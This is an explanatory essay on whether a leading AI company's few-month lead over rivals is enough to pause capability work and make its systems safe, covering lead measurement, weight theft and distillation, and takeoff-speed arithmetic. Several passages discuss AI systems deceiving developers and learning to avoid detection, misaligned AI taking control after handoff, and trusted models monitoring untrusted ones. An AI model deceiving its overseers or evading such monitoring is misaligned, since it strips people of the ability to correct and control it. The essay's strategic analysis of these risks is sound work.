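# Whether a short lead over competitors is enough to design safe AI, and what influence over the project that takes

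## The argument that a short lead could be enough

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is testing it. Researchers who worry about advanced AI think this work could take a long time, and that the companies and governments building the systems may not have long, because each fears that a competitor will get there first. AI strategists, who study how the world might avoid a catastrophe when very capable AI arrives, have therefore thought a lot about whether a project that is ahead of its competitors could use its lead to make its systems safe and still finish first.

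According to this argument, a company six months ahead of its competitors could spend four of those months on safety without needing their agreement. As its AI systems approached the point where they could do AI research without people, the company would stop making them more capable. It would put its researchers, its computers and the AI systems themselves to work on safety. It would then resume development, still two months ahead, with a design it had good reason to trust.

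That last feature explains much of the appeal. A treaty needs the agreement of many governments and usually takes years, whereas the management of one company can decide on a four-month pause. It is much less clear whether four months, or any lead a company could plausibly have, would be enough to design safe AI, and well-informed people disagree widely about this.

### What the terms mean

The project with the most capable AI is the frontrunner, and the next project behind it is the follower. The lead is the calendar time the follower needs to reach the capability the frontrunner has now. It is an amount of time, and the same six months can separate two fairly similar systems when progress is slow or two very different ones when progress is fast. To spend the lead is to hold back capability progress and do safety work while followers catch up. The part still unspent when the pause ends is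 the reserve. In the example:

reserve = lead − length of the pause = 6 − 4 = 2 months

This holds only if the follower keeps to the pace that the estimate of six months assumed.

How much can change in six months depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea of a very fast takeoff to I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this the "intelligence explosion".

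The handoff is the point along that path at which people entrust AI systems with further AI development and its safety. A company might choose that point deliberately, or it might pass it without deciding to, as its staff become too slow to follow what the systems are doing. The handoff matters a great deal to the argument about leads because people will do little of the safety work themselves after it. If the AI systems doing that work are misaligned, they could permanently take control from people. Takeover risk is the probability of that outcome.

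### Four premises

The plan works only if four things are true:

1. The lead exists, and it lasts at least as long as the pause.
2. The necessary safety work fits into the pause.
3. The people who want to do this work can direct the project.
4. The safe design still matters once rivals arrive.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The lead is an estimate, usually made by people who cannot see the competitor's internal work. If the frontrunner plans its pause around a six-month lead but the true lead is three months, it will fall into second place before the pause ends. Even a correctly estimated lead can disappear overnight if somebody steals the model.

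The safety work may take longer than four months. It may also be hard to know when it is finished. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky names this difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated operation to hide his doping. Suppose a company changes its training method and then catches its AI systems deceiving people less often. The systems may have become more honest, or they may have become better at working out when they would get caught. The number of incidents falls in both cases, so a company that watches only this number could end its pause wrongly believing it had succeeded.

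The same essay includes an invented argument between two people at an AI company that shows how a company can have a lead but be unwilling to use it for safety. One of them wants evidence that the risk is low before the company builds a larger system. When that fails, she suggests lobbying the government to regulate every company, then tighter security against foreign spies, and finally just a bigger share of the budget for speculative safety research. Her colleague rejects every request for much the same reason, that the company has to stay ahead. He thinks using up the lead on safety would defeat the purpose of having it. The scene is fiction and doesn't prove anything about real companies, but the reasoning is easy to recognise, and someone who reasons this way could be in charge of a company with a six-month lead.

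Two months after the frontrunner resumes, a follower could reach the level at which the frontrunner stopped, based on the numbers above. If the follower has no interest in the safe design, it will build the dangerous system anyway, slightly later. Much therefore depends on the safety cost, also called the alignment tax: the extra time, money or lost performance that the safe design requires. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, considers a fairly lucky case in which a safe system takes only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one. He still finds this nerve-wracking, because so many different players might try to build a system without the extra effort. The frontrunner would have to lower the safety cost enough for others to adopt its design willingly, stay so far ahead that their systems could do little harm, or find someone with the power to stop them.

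When a plan needs several things to go right, its chance of success is lower than the chance of any one of them. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes this point about the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, listing eight conditions and noting that the plan fails if any one of them does. Someone who gave each of the four premises here an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would give all four together about a 41 percent chance. This estimate is rough, because the premises are surely not independent (a management that cares about safety probably also guards its lead better) and some of them can fail partially. For example, a three-month lead may still be worth having even if the plan counted on six.

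### Where the idea comes from

The idea that one careful project could make AI safe for everyone predates today's AI companies. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate for them to work. Speeding up a desirable technology is "local" because a small group can do it with its own money and effort. Slowing a dangerous technology takes a majority, and stopping one altogether tends to take everybody. He then described a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. If that effect is real, a local strategy could work in principle, because somebody would have to build a friendly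 AI only once, in one place. But they would have to get it right on the first try and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

That picture does not include a pause. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely and wanted the design ready before they happened. He also saw little use in AI systems designed to stay below a fixed level of ability. He argued that such systems make no difference to the outcome unless they can defeat unlimited ones or prevent people from building them. This is an early version of the worry about rivals, and it applies fully to a project that stops permanently.

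People already disagreed about whether any project could get far ahead. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a long online debate about the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, doubted that a single insight into how to build such systems would carry one group far past the others. In his experience, overall design had mattered much less than getting many details right, and a group that is better at details tends to pull ahead slowly.

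In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. KatjaGrace (2014) summarizes the argument in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the relevant chapter. Bostrom's answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the next, which in past technological races has typically been between a few months and a few years. If AI progress accelerates steeply, even a project that begins its own rapid progress shortly after the leader could be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, an intelligence well beyond the human level. Bostrom also separates the group that works on a project from the group that controls it, which matters to anyone who hopes that worried researchers will decide what their employer does with its lead.

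The guide includes a dissent by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined unless its tools are overwhelmingly better. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Daniel Kokotajlo answered a similar objection in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted that the Industrial Revolution left no single nation dominant, since the leading countries kept each other in check, but argued that one project could still gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump in ability.

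This older dispute was more about power than safety, but it affects how much a safe design is worth. If Bostrom's fast scenario is right, a frontrunner that builds safe AI may be strong enough that followers cannot undo the result, though that much power in one company is alarming for other reasons. In Christiano's scenario, the frontrunner is never that strong. Its safe design would have to spread to others to do much good, so the design's cost would be decisive.

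Karnofsky shifted the emphasis from the power that a lead confers to the time it provides. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield, in which each player hopes to be ahead but a single mine could kill them all. A player who moves too fast sets off a mine, and one who moves too slowly lets somebody less careful get ahead. He hoped, among other things, for a "successful, careful AI project", meaning a company months ahead of the competition that puts its money, its best people and its most advanced AI systems into safety research, looking for measures it can publish for everyone to use. He thought a lead of several months might allow a huge amount of alignment research by AI systems and, if that failed, convincing demonstrations of the danger. He also said that, of the interventions he recommended, helping such companies had the largest downside, because outsiders can't reliably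 know how a company's leaders will behave. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is president of the AI company Anthropic and owns equity in it, which is relevant when weighing his hopes for careful companies.

### Greenblatt's plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four situations that differ in how much political will there is to deal with the risk, meaning roughly how much governments and company leaders are prepared to give up for safety. Each level of will corresponds to an amount of time. Greenblatt adds a fifth situation, Plan E, with the least political will.

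Plan A requires strong international cooperation and gives the cooperating countries about ten years, which is long enough to invest extensively in safety and make a slow, controlled transition to very capable AI. In Plan B, countries cooperate less, but the United States government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for a focused safety effort.

In Plan C, the situation from the opening example, a leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months over its competitors and is willing to use it to work on misalignment. No government provides additional time. With so little time, the company aims for a quick handoff to AI systems, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the result may be "janky" (hurried and improvised).

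Under Plan D, the company is barely interested in safety. A small team inside it has limited computing power and must decide which risks to spend it on. The team tries to get useful safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at the research organisation Redwood Research, had described a similar situation in *Ten people on the inside*. He advised, among other things, developing safety techniques now that such a team could later apply on a small budget. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated safety effort, and the useful thing left to do is build political will.

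Greenblatt estimates a takeover risk for each plan, which is lower where there is more will, and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. Others have worked more on the plans that require the most will. *Introducing Plan A* presents a 2026 proposal in which the United States and China set up a joint system for regulating AI because slowing down alone would be too risky for either.

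The ranking is helpful because it treats the lead as partly the result of people's choices. Plans A and B have extra years because governments decided to obtain them. Plans C and D could have the same lead over the nearest competitor but differ in who decides how to use it. In Plan D, the company could use a nine-month lead to develop new products, and its safety team could be unable to prevent this.

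### Lowering the risk and making AI safe

People who argue about short leads often conflate the claim that using a short lead for safety work lowers the takeover risk with the claim that it makes the outcome safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 50 percent if the frontrunner never pauses and 40 percent if it pauses for four months to work on safety. The pause would then be extremely valuable, but the outcome would still be far from safe.

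To show that a short lead lowers the risk, it is enough to show that some useful safety work would get done in the pause and that the pause would not create a larger danger elsewhere, for example by letting a reckless follower take first place. The stronger claim, that the lead makes the outcome safe, requires showing that the hardest part of the problem would be solved in that time and that the people in charge could tell it had been. The objection that alignment will take decades counts against this stronger claim, but it does not show that four months of work would be useless. Nor is a long list of useful things to do in four months evidence that the list is complete. Strategists who later worked out Plan C in detail recommend that a company in that position spend its lead on safety work, but they still regard a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely result.

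Confusing the claims also has practical consequences. If a short lead really does make AI safe, a company that considers itself careful has a strong reason to race for one, even though racing pushes its competitors to hurry too. One reader of Karnofsky's proposal objected that every AI company would cast itself as the careful project and feel more justified in pressing ahead. If a lead only lowers the risk somewhat, the reason to race is much weaker, because the danger added by racing might offset the benefit of using the lead. For a company that already has a lead, the smaller claim may still be reason enough to stop for four months.

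## Measuring the lead and keeping it

A company that plans to stop for four months needs to know how long the follower will take to reach its current level. Most published figures instead measure how long ago the frontrunner was at the follower's current level. The two numbers are the same if both companies advance at the same steady pace. But if the follower has just doubled its supply of chips, it may advance faster than the frontrunner did, in which case the published figure will overstate the lead.

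Outsiders estimate the gap between companies from test scores, the release dates of comparable models, or computing power. They can't see the gap between the companies' unreleased models, which is the one that matters most for a pause.

### Turning test scores into months

AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, almost twice as fast as before.

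In the table that Epoch AI published at the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 158.2 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has 156.2. The gap of two points converts into time like this:

2 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.143 years ≈ 7.4 weeks

2 points ÷ 15 points per year ≈ 0.133 years ≈ 6.9 weeks

By this measure OpenAI was about seven weeks ahead, even though Anthropic released its model a week before OpenAI did. Someone who treated the two models as comparable would have called it a tie.

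The scores are also much less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8, and ten points correspond to more than eight months of progress. Part of this error affects all models alike, because they took many of the same tests, so the difference between two models is more reliable than either score, but it can still change a lot. In an earlier table comparing American and Chinese models, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro 2.0 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a lead of seven weeks. In the May 2026 table, after Epoch AI had re-estimated the scale, GPT-5.2 is 0.3 points ahead. Further revisions are likely because the set of tests keeps growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index now includes seven more benchmarks.

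Another source of error is how much computing power the testers allow. A Lyptus Research study, reported by the news site The Decoder, measured the cyberattack tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. The task length that the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, the fivefold increase in budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than most of the leads under debate.

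### The first company and the second

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The top model changed 17 times between then and June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which uses Epoch AI's data. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held first place the longest, for just over three months.

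Seven weeks would be roughly the typical lead on the day of a model's release if a rival's model always took over next and companies released every model as soon as they had it. But a company's next model often overtakes its own last one. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 occasions on which the record passed from one company to another, even though its count runs to a later date. So in at least some of the 17 changes, the leading company kept its position, and its rivals took longer to overtake it than the model stayed at the top.

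Time in first place can also make a lead look larger than it is. A model may stay first for seven weeks with a rival a tenth of a point behind, because nobody releases anything in between. A company that decides to pause three weeks after its release has only four of those seven weeks left, unless it has a better model in-house.

First place still changes quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, entered the separate index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026) only in second place. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says the industry releases new models every two to six weeks. The public evidence therefore suggests that the first company is usually only weeks ahead of the second. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes a lead of two to nine months, and even two months is longer than the median stay in first place. A company in Plan C would probably have to be further ahead in private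 than it is in public.

### Open models and Chinese models

The next-closest competitors are easier to measure because many of them release open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it themselves. A closed model's weights stay on its developer's computers.

Government institutes have tested some of these models directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and a later Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index to calculate how much earlier a closed model had reached each open model's score. The newest results are in Epoch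 AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the testers compared | Open models, 2026 | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Best available, January to May | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis' index | GLM-5.2, June | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Five subjects, some tests secret | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | About 8 | CAISI |
| Overall capability | GLM-5.2, June | About 6 | CAISI |
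| Cyberattack skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Leading models, September | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Some of this spread comes from the rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model met this test if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the re-estimated versions of the index. This lenient rule gives an average gap of four months. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

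The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. At 14 to 15 points a year, that is about six and a half months. But OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about as many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An eight-point gap can therefore represent anywhere from four to more than eight months.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI, which had fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that were not public, estimated that the model was about eight months behind. Developers have a strong incentive to tune their models to well-known tests, and models already score so high on old tests that differences between them barely show. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5 percent. On a non-public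 test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, CAISI measured 42 percent for GLM-5.2 and 80 percent for Mythos Preview.

Two measures of a lead can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported in July that K3 had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models managed to run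 any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. The hard tasks are the better guide for a company planning a pause, because it needs to know when a follower could build something dangerous, and users' votes are weak evidence of that.

It's unclear whether the gap is closing. On cyberattack skills, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. AISI cautions that these figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months could mean that the gap has widened again, or only that the two organisations use different tests.

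The gap between American and Chinese models is largely the gap between closed and open-weight models, because the leading American models are closed and nearly all the leading Chinese ones are open-weight. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its tables show that Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025, and Kimi K2.5 passed its score about nine months later. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed its score after about eight and a half months.

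These leads are the kind that matter for a pause, and they are several times longer than the usual gap between the first and second American companies. But if OpenAI paused for six months because China was eight months behind, Anthropic or Google would probably overtake it within the first two months. Only someone able to hold back all the American companies at once could use the national lead.

### Computing power and unreleased models

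Computing power has been a poor guide to who is ahead, even though companies can't tune it to a test. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 half a year after Grok 4 with little more than a hundredth of Grok 4's training computation. Epoch AI marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin for the higher-scoring models to have used more computation. A gap in chips is a better guide to how fast each company could advance from here, particularly if AI systems do the research and the number of chips limits how many of them can work at once.

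The models that companies keep to themselves are the largest unknown. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers could not measure Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. They could test Fable 5, which Anthropic says uses the same underlying model with added safeguards. But those safeguards passed about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index to the older Opus 4.8, so the result reflects both models.

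Government testers sometimes have access to models that others can't test. CAISI ran Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, on the test with the Chrome flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Someone who could test only Opus 4.8 would have measured less than half of the gap between GLM-5.2's score and Anthropic's best. A single release can also change the lead suddenly. Epoch AI reviewed about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. A summary of that analysis on the website jc-aiwiki puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

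If each company's delay is the time for which it keeps a finished model to itself, then:

true lead = public gap + frontrunner's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public gap is two months, the frontrunner holds its models back for three months, and the follower holds its models back for one. The true lead is two plus three minus one, or four months. If the follower's delay is actually four months, the true lead is only one month. The frontrunner can know the public gap and its own delay fairly well, but it has to guess the follower's delay, which determines whether a four-month pause is safe. Such guesses can be badly wrong in either direction. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worked for years in fear of a German lead that did not exist.

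### How a lead disappears

All these estimates assume that the follower has to do its own work. It may instead steal the frontrunner's work, learn of it through leaks, hire its staff, read its publications or copy its models' answers. Each route has a remedy, but most remedies slow research down. There is little public data on how much, so the slowdowns given below are mostly matters of judgement.

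Theft of the model's weights is the quickest way to lose the lead. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips to run it catches up with the frontrunner the same day. Normally the frontrunner loses only one generation of models this way, because it will soon have a better one. During a four-month pause its best model stays the same, so thieves have four months to steal it and a stolen copy remains as good as anything the frontrunner has.

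AI systems are also making such attacks cheaper. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though UK AISI and CAISI stress that the network had no active defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

A company can protect the weights by keeping them on isolated computers, giving very few people access and limiting how much data can leave the building. These measures slow down everyone who trains or repairs the model. They may slow safety researchers more than most, because some safety research requires direct access to the weights, as AISI notes about its own work on open models.

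Suppose strict security slows research by 5 percent, so that the company loses 0.6 months of progress over a year. If it has a six-month lead that a theft would wipe out, the security makes up for this delay once it lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points (0.6 ÷ 6). With a seven-week lead, it would have to lower that chance by about 37 points. A company in a close race that thinks only about its position therefore has less reason to guard its weights, although a thief could do just as much harm with the stolen model.

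Methods are harder to guard than weights, since a good idea may fit into a few sentences. Just knowing that something works can help a follower, because it can stop spending money on the alternatives. In September 2024, OpenAI first showed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining in detail how it had built it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI describes as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the price.

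The usual defence is to tell each researcher only what they need for their own work. This probably slows research more than any other protection. Teams repeat experiments that have already failed in other teams, and nobody can combine findings from separate groups. It also makes safety work harder, because people looking for the causes of a model's bad behaviour need to know how their colleagues trained it.

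Staff who change employers take with them methods and an undocumented, practical sense of what goes wrong. Most leading American AI companies are in California, where the law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. The companies can pay people to stay, which costs money without slowing the work. Where the law allows it, they can also pay departing staff to wait several months before starting elsewhere. This works because what those staff know goes out of date as their former employer makes progress. During a pause in capability work, it goes out of date much more slowly, and researchers who would rather build larger models have a new reason to leave.

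Publication is the route a company controls best. Withholding papers barely slows the company in the first months, but over time it loses outside criticism and some recruits who want their work to be known. Followers also can't adopt a safe design they haven't seen. A natural compromise is to publish the safety methods and keep the rest secret, but the two overlap. Training models on human feedback began largely as safety research, and it later made chatbots much more useful and so easier to sell.

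The last route, distillation, needs no access to the company. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI names distillation and talent as ways Chinese and open-weight developers might keep up. The follower still needs chips and a decent model to start from, and its new model may learn to do well on familiar tasks without gaining the same ability on new ones.

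Companies try to detect and block customers who do this. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 cover distillation as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and they send suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this affects fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. The filters mostly affect customers, since a company's own researchers can work with the unfiltered model. The surest protection is not to sell the model. This doesn't slow research at first, but it gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. Withholding the model also makes the lead harder for outsiders to measure, including a trailing competitor that might be deciding whether it can safely slow down.

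## How the speed of the transition changes what a lead buys

A frontrunner that stops with a four-month lead has four months before the follower catches up, whether AI is improving slowly or very fast. In a fast transition the follower improves more quickly, but it also has a larger gap in capability to close.

### Two projects on the same curve

Let C(t) be the frontrunner's capability at time t, and suppose that it always rises. The follower runs along the same curve d months later, so its capability at time t is C(t − d). If the frontrunner stops at time T, its capability stays at C(T). The follower matches it when:

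C(t − d) = C(T), and therefore t = T + d

The frontrunner has d months whether capability rises in a straight line, doubles at regular intervals, or grows slowly for years and then rapidly.

Speed does change how far apart the two projects' systems are. If capability doubles every D months, then:

capability gap = 2^(d/D)

Capability here means some measurable ability, such as the amount of research a system can do on a given number of chips. A four-month lead makes the frontrunner's systems 1.26 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every 12 months, twice as capable if it doubles every 4 months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

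The frontrunner gives up much of this gap when it pauses, so it loses more by pausing in a fast transition. If capability doubles every 12 months, the company that uses four months of its six-month lead has systems 1.41 times as capable as the follower's before the pause and 1.12 times as capable afterwards. If capability doubles every month, its advantage shrinks from 64 times to 4 times. The company has two months of lead left in both cases, but its managers would find it much harder to give up the larger advantage.

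Stopping at the right level of capability is also harder when progress is fast. A company that stops a week later than it intended overshoots that level by 1.3 percent if capability doubles every year, and by about 17 percent if it doubles every month.

### What lengthens or shortens the lead

The lead stays at d months only while both projects follow the same curve. To reach the frontrunner's current level, the follower has to make progress that took the frontrunner four months. This takes eight months at half the frontrunner's pace and two months at twice its pace.

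A frontrunner whose AI systems speed up its own research widens the capability gap, but its lead in months doesn't necessarily grow. If the follower is on the same path of progress, it gets the same help once its own systems are equally good. The lead in months grows if the follower gets less out of equally good systems, perhaps because it has half as many chips to run them on.

Leaks and imitation shorten the lead, and knowing how a rival sped up its research may be as useful as knowing how it built a model. Before METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown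 Calls* (2026), writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. He also accepted that the missing details make METR's work harder to check.

The lead can shrink without anybody copying anything. Suppose the follower is four months behind when a new coding model that both projects can buy doubles their pace at the same time. The gap between their systems is initially unchanged, but the follower can now cover it in two months. A frontrunner that sells its best research tools therefore shortens its own lead.

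### How much work fits into the lead

The same AI systems could also help with the safety work. The research speed-up is how many times faster research gets done with AI help than by people alone. It won't apply to every task, so the time for a whole programme of work is:

time = W × ((1 − f) + f/k)

W is the length of the work in months at human speed, f is the share that AI can speed up, and k is the speed-up on that share. Suppose that the work would take people 24 months without help and that AI makes its share go ten times faster:

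| Share AI can speed up | Time with a tenfold speed-up | Time with an unlimited speed-up | Speed-up needed to finish in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7 months | 4.8 months | Impossible |
| 90% | 4.6 months | 2.4 months | 13.5 times |
| 95% | 3.5 months | 1.2 months | About 8 times |

If AI can speed up 80 percent of a 24-month project, the other 20 percent still takes 4.8 months, so the project can't fit into a four-month pause however fast the AI is. Raising the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold would save only 1.7 months. Using AI to speed up half of the remaining work tenfold would save 2.2 months. To finish in four months, AI has to speed up more than 83 percent of the work.

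The company may be able to hire more people for the unaided part, but this doesn't help with serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. More people can read unrelated reports at the same time, but they still have to wait for one experiment's result before starting another whose design depends on it. The pause must therefore last at least as long as the unaided serial work takes, unless the company does some of that work beforehand.

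Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already seen its effect. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review became the bottleneck as Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more of the company's code.

More computing power would help with only part of the problem. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety work during one week in July 2026. A pause could in principle multiply that by about 16, by freeing the rest for safety. The company could run many more AI researchers and experiments, but the work that people must do without AI would still go at human speed.

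Capability research has bottlenecks too. Greenblatt gives a rough way to estimate them in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He considers AI systems that are as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster. He assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing power, and that a shortage of chips for experiments cancels a quarter of the gain:

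overall speed-up = 2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 3/5 = 1.6

For employees who run ten times faster, he estimates an overall speed-up of about 3.2, because the shortage of chips becomes more severe. These are guesses, but they let us compare safety with capabilities. Under the formula above, a tenfold speed-up on 90 percent of the safety work makes the whole programme 5.3 times faster. Safety gains more than capabilities do if AI can speed up more than about 76 percent of the safety work tenfold. Anthropic notes that safety research often needs less computing power than training frontier models, which makes this somewhat more plausible.

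However, it is doubtful that AI can speed up that much of the work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because its results are harder to measure. One example is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem, in which AI systems that seem to be getting safer may only be getting better at avoiding detection. People may also find AI-produced research harder to understand, and lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues also see advantages. AI can free researchers from routine work and help monitor other AI systems, and it keeps much fuller records than people do. The share of the work that AI can speed up may therefore change as people get better at checking its output.

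### Slow, moderate and fast transitions

The three doubling times can stand for a slow, a moderate and a fast transition:

| | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every | 12 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Time for a thousandfold gain | 10 years | 3 years and 4 months | 10 months |
| Gain during a three-month investigation | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Followers within a factor of two | Up to 12 months behind | Up to 4 months behind | Up to 1 month behind |
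| Advantage from a six-month lead | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| Advantage after a four-month pause | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |

Real progress is unlikely to stay in one column. Lyptus Research found that the length of cyberattack tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, a rate between the slow and moderate cases. If AI systems take over more of the research, a company could start the transition in the slow column and finish it in the fast one. If its competitors followed the same curve four months behind, its advantage would grow from 1.26 times to 16 times while its lead stayed at four months.

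Warning time differs enormously between the columns. In the slow case, governments and companies have years between the first worrying signs and systems a thousand times as capable. In the fast case they have less than a year, which is hardly enough to pass a law. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that a slower transition also gives institutions longer access to AI systems that can help them understand the situation and respond to it. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI.)

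A slow transition gives people more chances to learn from failures. Suppose an AI system deceives its developers, and they need three months to find out why. In a slow transition, they can apply the lesson to systems only slightly better than the one that failed. In a fast one, the company's newest systems are eight times as capable by the end of the investigation, and may fail in ways the old one couldn't. Even at today's pace, Anthropic finished training at least one new model, and probably two, during the eleven weeks METR spent studying its progress.

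Forethought expects that a rapid rise in capabilities would also weaken one of the more practical ways of controlling AI systems, which is using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. In the slow case, a model that the company has tested for six months is about 70 percent as capable as its newest one. In the fast case, it is only 1/64 as capable, so the company has to choose between a model it understands and one capable enough to monitor the newest.

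The faster the transition, the fewer serious rivals the frontrunner has. If capability doubles every year, the best open-weight developers, who are several months behind, have systems well over half as capable as the frontrunner's. If it doubles every month, perhaps one other American company is that close, and possibly none. In a slow transition, many competitors therefore have to adopt a safe design. In a fast one, the frontrunner may not need their agreement, but it has very little time to make sure that its own systems are safe.

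Forethought expects takeover risk to be higher when the transition is fast. But it points out that the period before very capable AI may carry a high risk of engineered pandemics and of war between great powers, and a slower transition means longer exposure to both.

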